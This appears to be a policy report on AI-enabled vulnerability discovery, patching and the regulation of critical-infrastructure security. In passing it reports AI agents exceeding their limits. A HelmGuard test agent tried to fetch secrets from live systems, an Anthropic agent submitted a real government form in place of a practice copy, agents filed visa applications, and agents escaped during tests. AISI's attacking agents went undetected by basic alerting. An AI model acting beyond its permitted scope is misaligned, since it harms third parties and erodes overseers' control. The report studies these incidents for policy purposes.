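An AI product can change without the operator's knowledge, and a vendor that rents its model from a developer may not notice an update either. The contract can require notice of changes and keep the product on a specific version, and a short daily test can check for unexpected differences. However, staying on one version leaves its flaws in place, and the developer may eventually withdraw it.

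The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which generally excludes changes that the vendor planned for in its original assessment. The rule makes sense if the vendor's plan specifies the tests that each update must pass. If the vendor states only that the model will be updated, the first assessment could end up covering a very different product.

Retesting helps only if the operator can act on a bad result. The guidance on agents recommends having a way to return to an earlier working version, and the guidance on OT calls for a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. An operator with neither may have to keep using a product that has failed its test.

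## Finding software flaws and getting them repaired

A test reduces risk only if someone repairs the flaws it finds. AI has made finding software flaws much cheaper, but people still do most of the work of confirming and repairing them.

In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and industrial devices. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the search produced 2,300 candidate flaws, of which OpenAI reproduced 1,700. It also produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched just over 100 kernel flaws of the same type. At that pace, they would need about three months to repair another 948, even if nobody reported any more.

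Someone has to check each reported flaw before repairing it. Claude Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainer concluded that three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Suppose a government department confirms 500 flaws a month in its systems and can repair 300. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 1,200 after six months. If better scanning raises the number of confirmed flaws to 700 a month and the department hires no more staff, the backlog reaches 2,400 in the same period.

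### A report's path through Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws found with AI and coordinates their repair. Executive Order 14409 gave the job to the Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA (Inside Privacy, 2026). CISA helps run the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon supports it.

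Suppose a researcher's AI model finds a flaw in software that water companies use to maintain pumps remotely. Officials have described some of the steps only in outline, but the report would go roughly as follows:

1. Submission: The researcher fills in a form on VINCE, a reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosted until CISA launched its own version in September. The report stays pending until a coordinator accepts it, as CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes.
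2. Removal of duplicates: Gold Eagle's software looks for other reports of the same flaw. In CISA's existing process, analysts also check old cases and the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws.
3. Validation: Analysts ask the vendor to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory assesses what an attacker could do with it, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).
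4. Ranking: AI sorts the reports so that analysts can examine the most dangerous first.
5. Notice to the vendor: An analyst puts the researcher and the vendor in touch. This may happen before validation is complete, since the vendor helps with it.
6. Patch: The vendor writes and tests a repair. A White House official said that industry and government engineers would also help to fix flaws.
7. Distribution: Gold Eagle sends information about the flaw and its repair to vendors, operators and agencies. In July its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

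Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot force the vendor to repair the flaw or the water company to install the patch. The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would join.

The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Neither statement shows how many repairs Gold Eagle has led to. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wants the government to record a baseline so it can later measure whether the clearinghouse helped.

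Moussouris also doubts that there are enough analysts, and CISA's takeover of the platform does not by itself add any. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she says that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre lacks the funding for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, thinks a new government body is unnecessary because industry already does the work well. The Linux Foundation runs a similar programme called Akrites, and the security company Chainguard runs one called Athena. Most researchers will also keep reporting flaws directly to the people who maintain the software.

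Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, does think the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. That is probably Gold Eagle's most useful function for infrastructure. The government knows which industries hostile states are targeting, and it can suggest other protections to a plant that can't install the patch.

Companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no repair yet, for fear of legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such information, but the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the act would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. The White House official said that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

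### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is a private counterpart to government efforts. Anthropic and its partner companies use Claude models to search important software for flaws. The partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company VulnCheck, has checked these claims against Anthropic's public list of the flaws it has reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives these figures after five months:

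| Stage | Findings | Share of all claimed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 | 100% |
| On the public list | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Reported to a maintainer, repair not confirmed | 2,096 | 8% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Repaired | 202 | 0.8% |

The number of repairs is uncertain because Anthropic's dashboard gives a different figure, 421. On either figure, maintainers have repaired less than 2% of the claimed findings. Anthropic says human checking limits how quickly it can report flaws.

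Anthropic also claims that 91.4% of its findings are genuine. Garrity doubts this because the list contains more withdrawn findings than repaired ones. But withdrawing a finding is usually quicker than repairing a flaw, so withdrawals may outnumber repairs at first. If Anthropic withdrew no more findings, about 91% of the list would remain. The list therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, but the claim depends on more than 2,000 cases that maintainers have yet to settle.

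Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If a clearinghouse relied on Claude's ratings, nearly every report would get top priority. VulnCheck sells information that helps customers rank flaws, so it benefits from doubts about AI ratings, but the gap comes from Anthropic's own list.

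Delay also wastes effort. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

### British searches of government systems

UK AISI searched its own cloud system for misconfigurations, which are unsafe settings rather than coding errors. For two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to test a separate copy of its research platform that held no real data. The copy had the same settings as the live platform, so any weakness in it also applied to the live one. The models acted as an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access trying to reach other people's data.

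AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods. In the simplest, a model read the platform's source code and listed possible problems. In the second, an agent attacked a copy of the platform by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Reading the code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described deliberate design choices, and others problems AISI had already dealt with elsewhere in the code. AISI did not publish the share of false reports. This method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

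Both kinds of attack uncovered a serious weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding the engineers' time.

A working attack is better evidence than a written warning because it shows that the weakness is real, and it also tests the defenders' monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system detected none of the agents' activity, while AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged some of it.

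The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did a similar study on a larger scale. Teams met weekly to search the public code of nine government departments with frontier models, building their own tools and copying whatever worked best. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that they found more than 400 vulnerabilities and that the government patched hundreds of flaws.

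This repair record is much better than Glasswing's, though the British flaws may have been easier to fix. The departments also owned the code and could assign staff to repair it, whereas Anthropic has to persuade outside maintainers, many of them volunteers. Governments could therefore make quick progress by starting with their own software.

### Ranking flaws by risk

An organisation with a backlog needs to decide what to repair first. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. CyberScoop lists the four circumstances that make a flaw more urgent:

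- The affected system is exposed to the internet.
- Attackers are already exploiting the flaw.
- An attacker can fully automate the attack.
- The attack gives control of the system.

These criteria can reverse a ranking based on technical severity, which is commonly scored from 0 to 10. In this invented example, the least severe flaw is the most urgent:

| Flaw | Severity | Exposed to the internet | Known exploitation | Repair |
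|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | 9.8 | No | No | Third |
| Public website | 8.5 | Yes | No | Second |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | First |

Ranking also changes what the invented department's backlog contains. Suppose 25 of its 500 new flaws each month are both exposed and already under attack. If staff repair 300 of the month's flaws at random, they will fix about 15 of those 25, leaving about 60 dangerous flaws after six months. If they repair the dangerous ones first, none will remain. The backlog will still be 1,200 flaws, but it will pose much less risk.

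There is good evidence that attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, but that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities so far that year. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws was not growing, even though the CVE list was growing rapidly. Gazlay goes further and says that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored".

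That advice has two weaknesses. Known exploitation covers only past attacks, and attackers can now use AI to write a new one within minutes of learning about a flaw. Attackers can also combine flaws that look minor individually, as the models did in AISI's five-step attack. Most of the kernel flaws OpenAI found would rank low on exposure because an attacker needs some access to the system first, but someone with a stolen password already has it. Ranking therefore works best alongside tests that follow an intruder's whole route.

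An operator can rank the flaws in its software only if it knows which programs it runs. Gazlay wants agencies to keep complete inventories and require vendors to list the components in their products. Without such a list, the water company might not know that its pump software contains a vulnerable program.

The directive does not bind private operators, though CISA encourages them to follow it. It will affect some private companies indirectly because FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

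### Patching operational technology

Even when a plant ranks a flaw as its top priority, it may have to wait while several organisations prepare the patch. CVE-2026-98432, a Linux flaw that became public in October, let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The kernel's maintainers released a fix in mid-October that changed only four lines of code. By 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their customers, had not finished their own updates.

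If a vendor's controller used one of those versions, the vendor would have to wait for the update and then test it on its own equipment. The plant would test it again, probably on a spare controller, and install it during a planned outage.

Suppose the plant has an outage every 90 days. A patch that arrives at a random time will wait an average of 45 days for the next one. Attackers also often use a flaw before a patch for it exists. The security company Mandiant reported in March that patches came an average of seven days after the attacks. On those figures, the plant would be exposed for about 52 days.

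In the meantime, the operator can keep attackers from reaching the flaw. For the Linux flaw, it could turn off the vulnerable networking feature or have a firewall reject the unusual type of traffic that triggers it. A firewall on a separate machine suits a plant better, because turning the feature off can require restarting the services that use it. The operator should first check that the firewall doesn't block genuine commands to the equipment.

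These protections are less certain than a repair, because an attacker may get around the firewall or already be inside it. Operators also need ways to detect and contain intruders across the network, as NCSC New Zealand recommends. Gazlay advises anyone who runs critical systems to know what data leaves those systems. Operators should notice, for example, if a controller that normally sends readings to one office computer contacts an unknown address.

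Operators can easily forget temporary protections. If an engineer later removes a firewall rule without knowing that it shields an unpatched flaw, the flaw becomes reachable again. A record linking each rule to the patch that will replace it reduces this risk. For old equipment that will never get a patch, the operator needs to maintain and test the protection until the equipment is replaced.

### The danger of a central store

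A clearinghouse can see connections that a single vendor cannot, such as the same vulnerable component in water pumps and hospital equipment. To do this, it has to collect details of unrepaired flaws. Moussouris calls such a collection "a juicy target", because a thief could get in one place what would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies.

Information about unrepaired flaws already leaks. In October someone revealed a flaw nicknamed php2shell a day early, and details of a batch of Linux kernel flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. Hackaday, citing the internet company Akamai, reports that a researcher published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and that attackers tried to use it before most administrators knew about the flaw. Gold Eagle has to share details with many vendors and operators, so protecting its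 database will not be enough to prevent leaks.

How much a thief could steal depends on how long the clearinghouse keeps each report:

Reports in the store = reports arriving per month × months each report stays

A clearinghouse that receives 500 reports a month will hold about 250 at a time if it keeps each for two weeks, and 3,000 if it keeps each for six months. It could limit the damage by passing reports on quickly and deleting working attack code as soon as vendors have confirmed a flaw. It could keep a short record of the affected product to recognise duplicates.

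Intelligence agencies might also want to keep some flaws secret to use against foreign targets. The NSA has a consulting role in Gold Eagle, and the White House did not say in its launch announcement whether agencies may use the reports this way. They have a clear incentive to do so, since RAND researchers found that attacks based on undisclosed flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

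AI makes keeping software flaws secret riskier for the public and probably less useful to the agencies. If one model can find a flaw, a hostile state's model may find it too, and American operators would remain exposed while the NSA withheld it. The mere suspicion that agencies withhold flaws could also discourage researchers and companies from reporting them. A public rule that every confirmed report goes to the vendor within a fixed number of days, with no exception for intelligence use, would address both problems.

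With such a rule and short storage times, a central store of flaw reports is probably worth the risk, because vendors would learn of flaws sooner and a thief would find fewer of them. If reports wait months for an analyst, researchers would do better to contact vendors directly and send the clearinghouse only flaws that affect several vendors or sectors.

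## What governments can require of operators, vendors and auditors

Gold Eagle can tell a vendor about a flaw but cannot make the vendor repair it. Whether any public body can require a repair depends on the law in each sector, which often treats operators, vendors and developers differently.

### From advice to penalties

| Instrument | Example | Whom it reaches | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
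| Guidance | The multinational principles for AI in OT | Anyone who chooses to follow it | None directly |
| Purchasing conditions | FedRAMP's rules for cloud services | Vendors and developers that sell to the government | Lost sales |
| Licence conditions | Cyber security plans at US nuclear plants | Operators that need a licence | Fines, or losing the licence |
| Statutory duty, lightly enforced | Risk assessments by US water systems | Operators | Often little |
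| Statutory duty with heavy penalties | Security standards for the US grid | Operators | Large fines |

Guidance becomes binding when a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it. The Pentagon, for example, wrote a NIST security standard into its contracts and let contractors vouch for their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found contractors had not consistently followed the standard. Since late 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in certification by outside assessors for many contracts that involve sensitive information.

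Purchasing conditions are quick to introduce because they usually need no new law, but a vendor can ignore them if it doesn't need the buyer. A federal department can insist on a test before it buys an AI product, but a town water company buying one licence usually can't.

### Electricity and water in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded non-profit, writes security standards for the high-voltage grid and large power stations. The standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. A utility that breaks one can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day.

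The standards require a utility to look for vulnerabilities in its most important control systems at least every 15 months and, where feasible, to test for them actively at least every three years, normally on a copy of the system. The utility must also check for new security patches every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. The second option suits equipment that can't be restarted until the next outage. The standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks, which the states regulate.

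Federal powers over water are much weaker. A 2018 law requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, every five years. They send the EPA only a certificate that they have done so. The law does not require a penetration test, and it does not cover about four in five community water systems because they are too small.

In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further by telling states to check cyber security during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged the policy, an appeals court suspended it, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

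The existing legal duty has not worked well either. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply with the 2018 law, and that some still used default passwords. Nobody outside the company had read a system's assessment until an inspector arrived.

### Operators in the EU, Britain and Australia

The EU's NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and transport. Operators must manage cyber risks, check that their measures work, and secure their suppliers. Authorities can inspect the most important operators, scan their systems and order an independent audit. The maximum fine for those operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission was still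 pursuing 19 that had not fully done so.

Britain regulates operators under rules from 2018. Many regulators use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to judge compliance. It describes about 40 outcomes, such as being able to detect an intruder. An assessor uses lists of good and bad signs to decide whether the operator has achieved each one. The framework is guidance, but a poor result can lead a regulator to enforce the underlying legal duty. A 2025 revision added material on AI-related risks. According to techUK, the NCSC is now making the framework easier to use.

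The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the British rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers. The attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS, shows why the Bill would cover suppliers. It led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Operators would have to notify regulators of an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. Fines for serious breaches would reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

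The bill had not yet become law in late 2026, when MPs debated the House of Lords' changes. If the two Houses agree, the next stage is royal assent.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has the strongest testing power of the four. The government can designate a "system of national significance" and then require its operator to run a cyber security exercise or a vulnerability assessment. If the operator can't or won't carry out the assessment, the government can send an official to do it.

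| Rules | Testing | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| US electricity standards | Regular vulnerability assessments | 1 hour |
| US water law of 2018 | Risk assessment every five years | No general federal deadline yet |
| EU NIS2 | Authorities can order audits and scans | 24 hours |
| UK bill | Regulators inspect; many use the NCSC framework | 24 hours |
| Australian Act | Exercises and assessments for designated systems | 12 hours |

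None of these specifically requires preparing for or testing against an AI-enabled attack. Most use general wording that covers an intruder whatever tools it uses, so regulators could already ask for such a test. General wording doesn't go out of date when attackers change tools, but it also lets an operator claim to comply by running the same test as five years ago.

### What the British bill says about AI

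The British bill comes closest to naming AI, in an amendment that the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed in February 2026. The amendment would have required incident reports to specify whether an autonomous system had failed in a way not previously seen in the sector, so it concerned agents that escape control rather than attackers who use AI. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that the minister called the bill technology-agnostic and that Spencer withdrew the amendment.

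The UK government changed its position after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen, and detailed rules will follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

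In *Cyber security*, Miller, chief technology officer at HelmGuard, objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. HelmGuard is a security company that could gain from stricter rules, but the clause's wording is indeed unclear. When an MP asked which incidents it would cover, the minister suggested that he might need to reply by letter. Miller also describes an agent at HelmGuard that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Under the bill, reporting such a near-miss would be voluntary.

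An August list of proposed amendments went much further. It would require regulated AI services to prove that they can neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026). No developer could literally prove this, because no number of failed attacks on a cyber range rules out a rare success.

Peers also proposed giving UK AISI statutory powers and creating a single cyber regulator (Mondaq, *Digital Explainer*). The government rejected the single regulator. Twelve regulators currently share the work, so each can know its industry, but it is harder to hold a hospital and a power company to the same standard. The government also resisted a proposed "kill switch" for AI models that malfunction, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). In September,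 however, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

### Incident reports under CIRCIA

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will replace a mainly voluntary reporting system. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to the attack on Colonial Pipeline and the SolarWinds attack, in which spies entered government networks through the company's software.

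Under the proposed rule, an operator must report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If staff at a water company find encrypted computers at 9am on Tuesday and realise that the attack is serious, the company must report it by 9am on Friday. If the company pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday.

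An incident that seriously affects safety or operations, for example, counts as substantial whether or not the attacker used AI. If a developer's test agent broke into a water company's systems, the water company would have to report it. The developer generally would not, because the duty falls on the organisation experiencing the incident, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The water company would usually know less than the developer about why the agent did it.

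The CIRCIA reporting duty is not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still under review on 10 November. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law. In the meantime, CISA has expanded its existing report form to ask for more detail about attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

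CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The proposal generally exempted small businesses but included some small operators that provide important services, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people. The final rule may cover a different set of organisations, since industry and members of Congress complained that the proposal was too broad.

An operator may also have to report the same incident to others. Defence contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Under the CIRCIA proposal, a report to another federal agency would suffice if CISA has an agreement with that agency. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's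 *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

If CISA suspects that an operator has hidden an incident, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report, but it bars regulators from punishing an operator for something they learned only from its report. This protection gives operators a reason to be frank, though it doesn't apply if a regulator finds the same failing during an inspection.

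A 72-hour reporting deadline is too late to warn the next victim of an ARTEX attack, which can succeed within hours. The reports would be more useful for estimating how often attackers succeed in each sector, a figure no US agency has now.

### What the EU requires of vendors

Operators can't fix flaws in a vendor's product on their own, so the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the vendor. The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including AI products that customers install, but generally not models that developers offer only as online services.

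The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) confirms that they are live. When a vendor learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must:

- send an early warning within 24 hours
- provide more detail within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They create the same danger as Gold Eagle's database, because some will describe flaws that have no patch yet. But vendors only have to report flaws that attackers are already using, so a thief would learn less.

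The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Vendors will have to design products securely, list their main software components and repair flaws without delay. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if customers can be expected to use the product for longer. A controller that plants typically run for 15 years should therefore get updates for more than five years. Vendors that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

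Most vendors, including makers of ordinary industrial controllers, may assess their own compliance, but firewalls need an outside assessment. The Commission's first draft had put controllers for essential services in a stricter category. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the vendor later changes them substantially, so plants will contain exempt equipment for many years. The reporting duties still apply to these older products.

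The United States has no general equivalent. A federal agency can refuse to buy an insecure product, but a private operator has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

### State laws on AI developers

In the United States, the states have set most of the binding rules that apply specifically to frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

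The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone is killed or injured, although certain kinds of deception by a model also count. A developer would probably not have to report a test agent that entered a water company's office network but hurt nobody. The law would therefore not cover the events that give the earliest warning of threats to infrastructure.

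Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. Models' cyber skills grow too quickly for a yearly audit to keep up with each model, but the auditor could still check whether the developer tested each one before release, acted on the results and reported its incidents.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new Californian laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. The two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, began in 2025 with different approaches. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register is the safer idea, because if a certificate protects developers in court, they will look for the body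 that grants one most easily.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised internal controls to stop its models from hacking, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

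The Accord contains no penalty and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. It may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them could face such a case. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the Accord's measures compulsory.

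The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, may recommend a legal duty to report incidents. Hindustan Times reports that its charter covers whether AI companies should have to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force has already told developers to disclose incidents, without citing a clear legal power.

The Force is considering compulsory reports. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used an episode involving Anthropic's agents to explain why, and said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. One agent was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the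 company's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

The Force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. It has also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, one of which is cyber security and critical infrastructure (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). Clayton said the Force's first meeting, in October, also set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carry out the Accord (RedState).

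The Force's own report is due within 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the start of the Force's work in mid-October, which would move the deadline to about 12 February. Any recommendation in the report would be non-binding, and a general reporting duty with fines would probably need a new law. Democratic representative Lori Trahan complains that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress.

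### Who checks the auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

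A pollution reading is easier to repeat than an attack on a company's network, so cyber audits may not improve as much. But cyber auditors face the same commercial pressure. Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor $1 million on average (0.5 × 5 × $400,000). If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that cost ($1 million ÷ 0.05). If a government team repeated enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 25%, the penalty would only have to exceed $4 million.

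Existing schemes differ in who chooses and pays the auditor. NERC's regional organisations audit electricity companies with their own staff, so a utility can't choose a lenient auditor. Under NIS2, an authority can order an independent audit, but the operator normally pays for it. The Accord is weaker, because Crowell & Moring's summary of it calls for an "independent external auditor" but gives no rule on who selects or pays the auditor, or who may read the report.

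Corporate accounting offers a compromise. After the Enron scandal, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose them. It also barred auditors from selling certain other services to the same client and created a public board to inspect their work. The Accord's board committee resembles the committee of independent directors, but the Accord has no equivalent of the public board.

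Even an independent auditor may not know how to test the system. Someone who can read a developer's safety policy may be unable to judge an agent's transcripts, and a good network tester may never have worked in a water plant. Accreditation should therefore state what kind of system an auditor can assess. The NCSC plans a similar scheme for companies that simulate attacks. According to techUK, the Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme is due to start in basic form in late 2026 and will give customers assurance about those suppliers.

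A skilled auditor also needs access to a developer's finished product, the models it uses internally and its logs from failed tests. At an operator, the auditor needs access to night-shift staff and to contractors who log in remotely. The law should let auditors report any refusal to the regulator, because a company could otherwise limit the audit to the parts that work.

Publishing full audit reports would help attackers, but keeping them entirely secret would hide weak audits. A public summary could state who did the audit, who paid for it, what the auditor asked to see, what the company refused to provide, and how many serious problems remain open. The regulator would receive the technical details.

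### Whether to compel or persuade

The main argument for compulsion is that weak operators rarely volunteer. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general scanned the internet-facing systems of 1,062 US drinking water suppliers without being asked. It found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, which served about 26.6 million people. CISA's red team, by contrast, tests private operators only if they invite it. AI developers have also been slow to give notice voluntarily, as Australia found after OpenAI's breach there.

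The EPA's inspections show that a duty achieves little if nobody checks it. Even strict enforcement doesn't prevent every failure. In 2019 NERC fined a group of electricity companies $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. The penalty is evidence that the companies had neglected their duties, but also that NERC could find and punish the neglect. Similarly, testers keep finding weak passwords in British banks after years of compulsory tests, but regulators now at least know about the problem.

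Voluntary schemes are faster than binding rules. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their incident practices within months of the summer's escapes, while the CIRCIA rulemaking has taken more than four years. When Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, it could not have anticipated agents that attack outsiders during tests.

They may also get more candid information. Law firms already advise companies to prepare for CIRCIA in ways that keep information confidential. Mondaq's article on the rule's progress suggests rehearsing an incident under the direction of outside lawyers, which would ideally protect the discussion from disclosure in court. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends investigating incidents under legal privilege. This advice is sensible for each company, but it could leave CISA with reports that contain little more than the law requires.

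Requirements also risk becoming a box-ticking exercise. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports that the security company NCC Group doubts whether the British bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements". American pipeline regulation suggests a remedy. After the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to take detailed technical measures, some of which the companies said did not suit their equipment. In 2022 the agency began specifying results instead, such as keeping an OT system running safely when the IT network is compromised. Companies could choose their methods but had to test whether they worked.

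US aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, but pilots and other staff can choose to report near-misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

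Reporting of AI incidents could be divided the same way. If an agent enters someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the victim and the government within a fixed time. If the developer's defences stop the agent first, as HelmGuard's did, staff could report the incident in confidence to a body with no power to fine anyone. CAISI could receive such reports now, but developers will still fear legal trouble until a law limits how regulators can use the reports.

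## Staff, money and the choice of whom to test

To test an operator, a government needs people who can attack a network and understand what the attack would do to the plant. Few people can do both. CISA, which would do much of this work in the United States, has lost about a third of its staff.

### Staff and budgets

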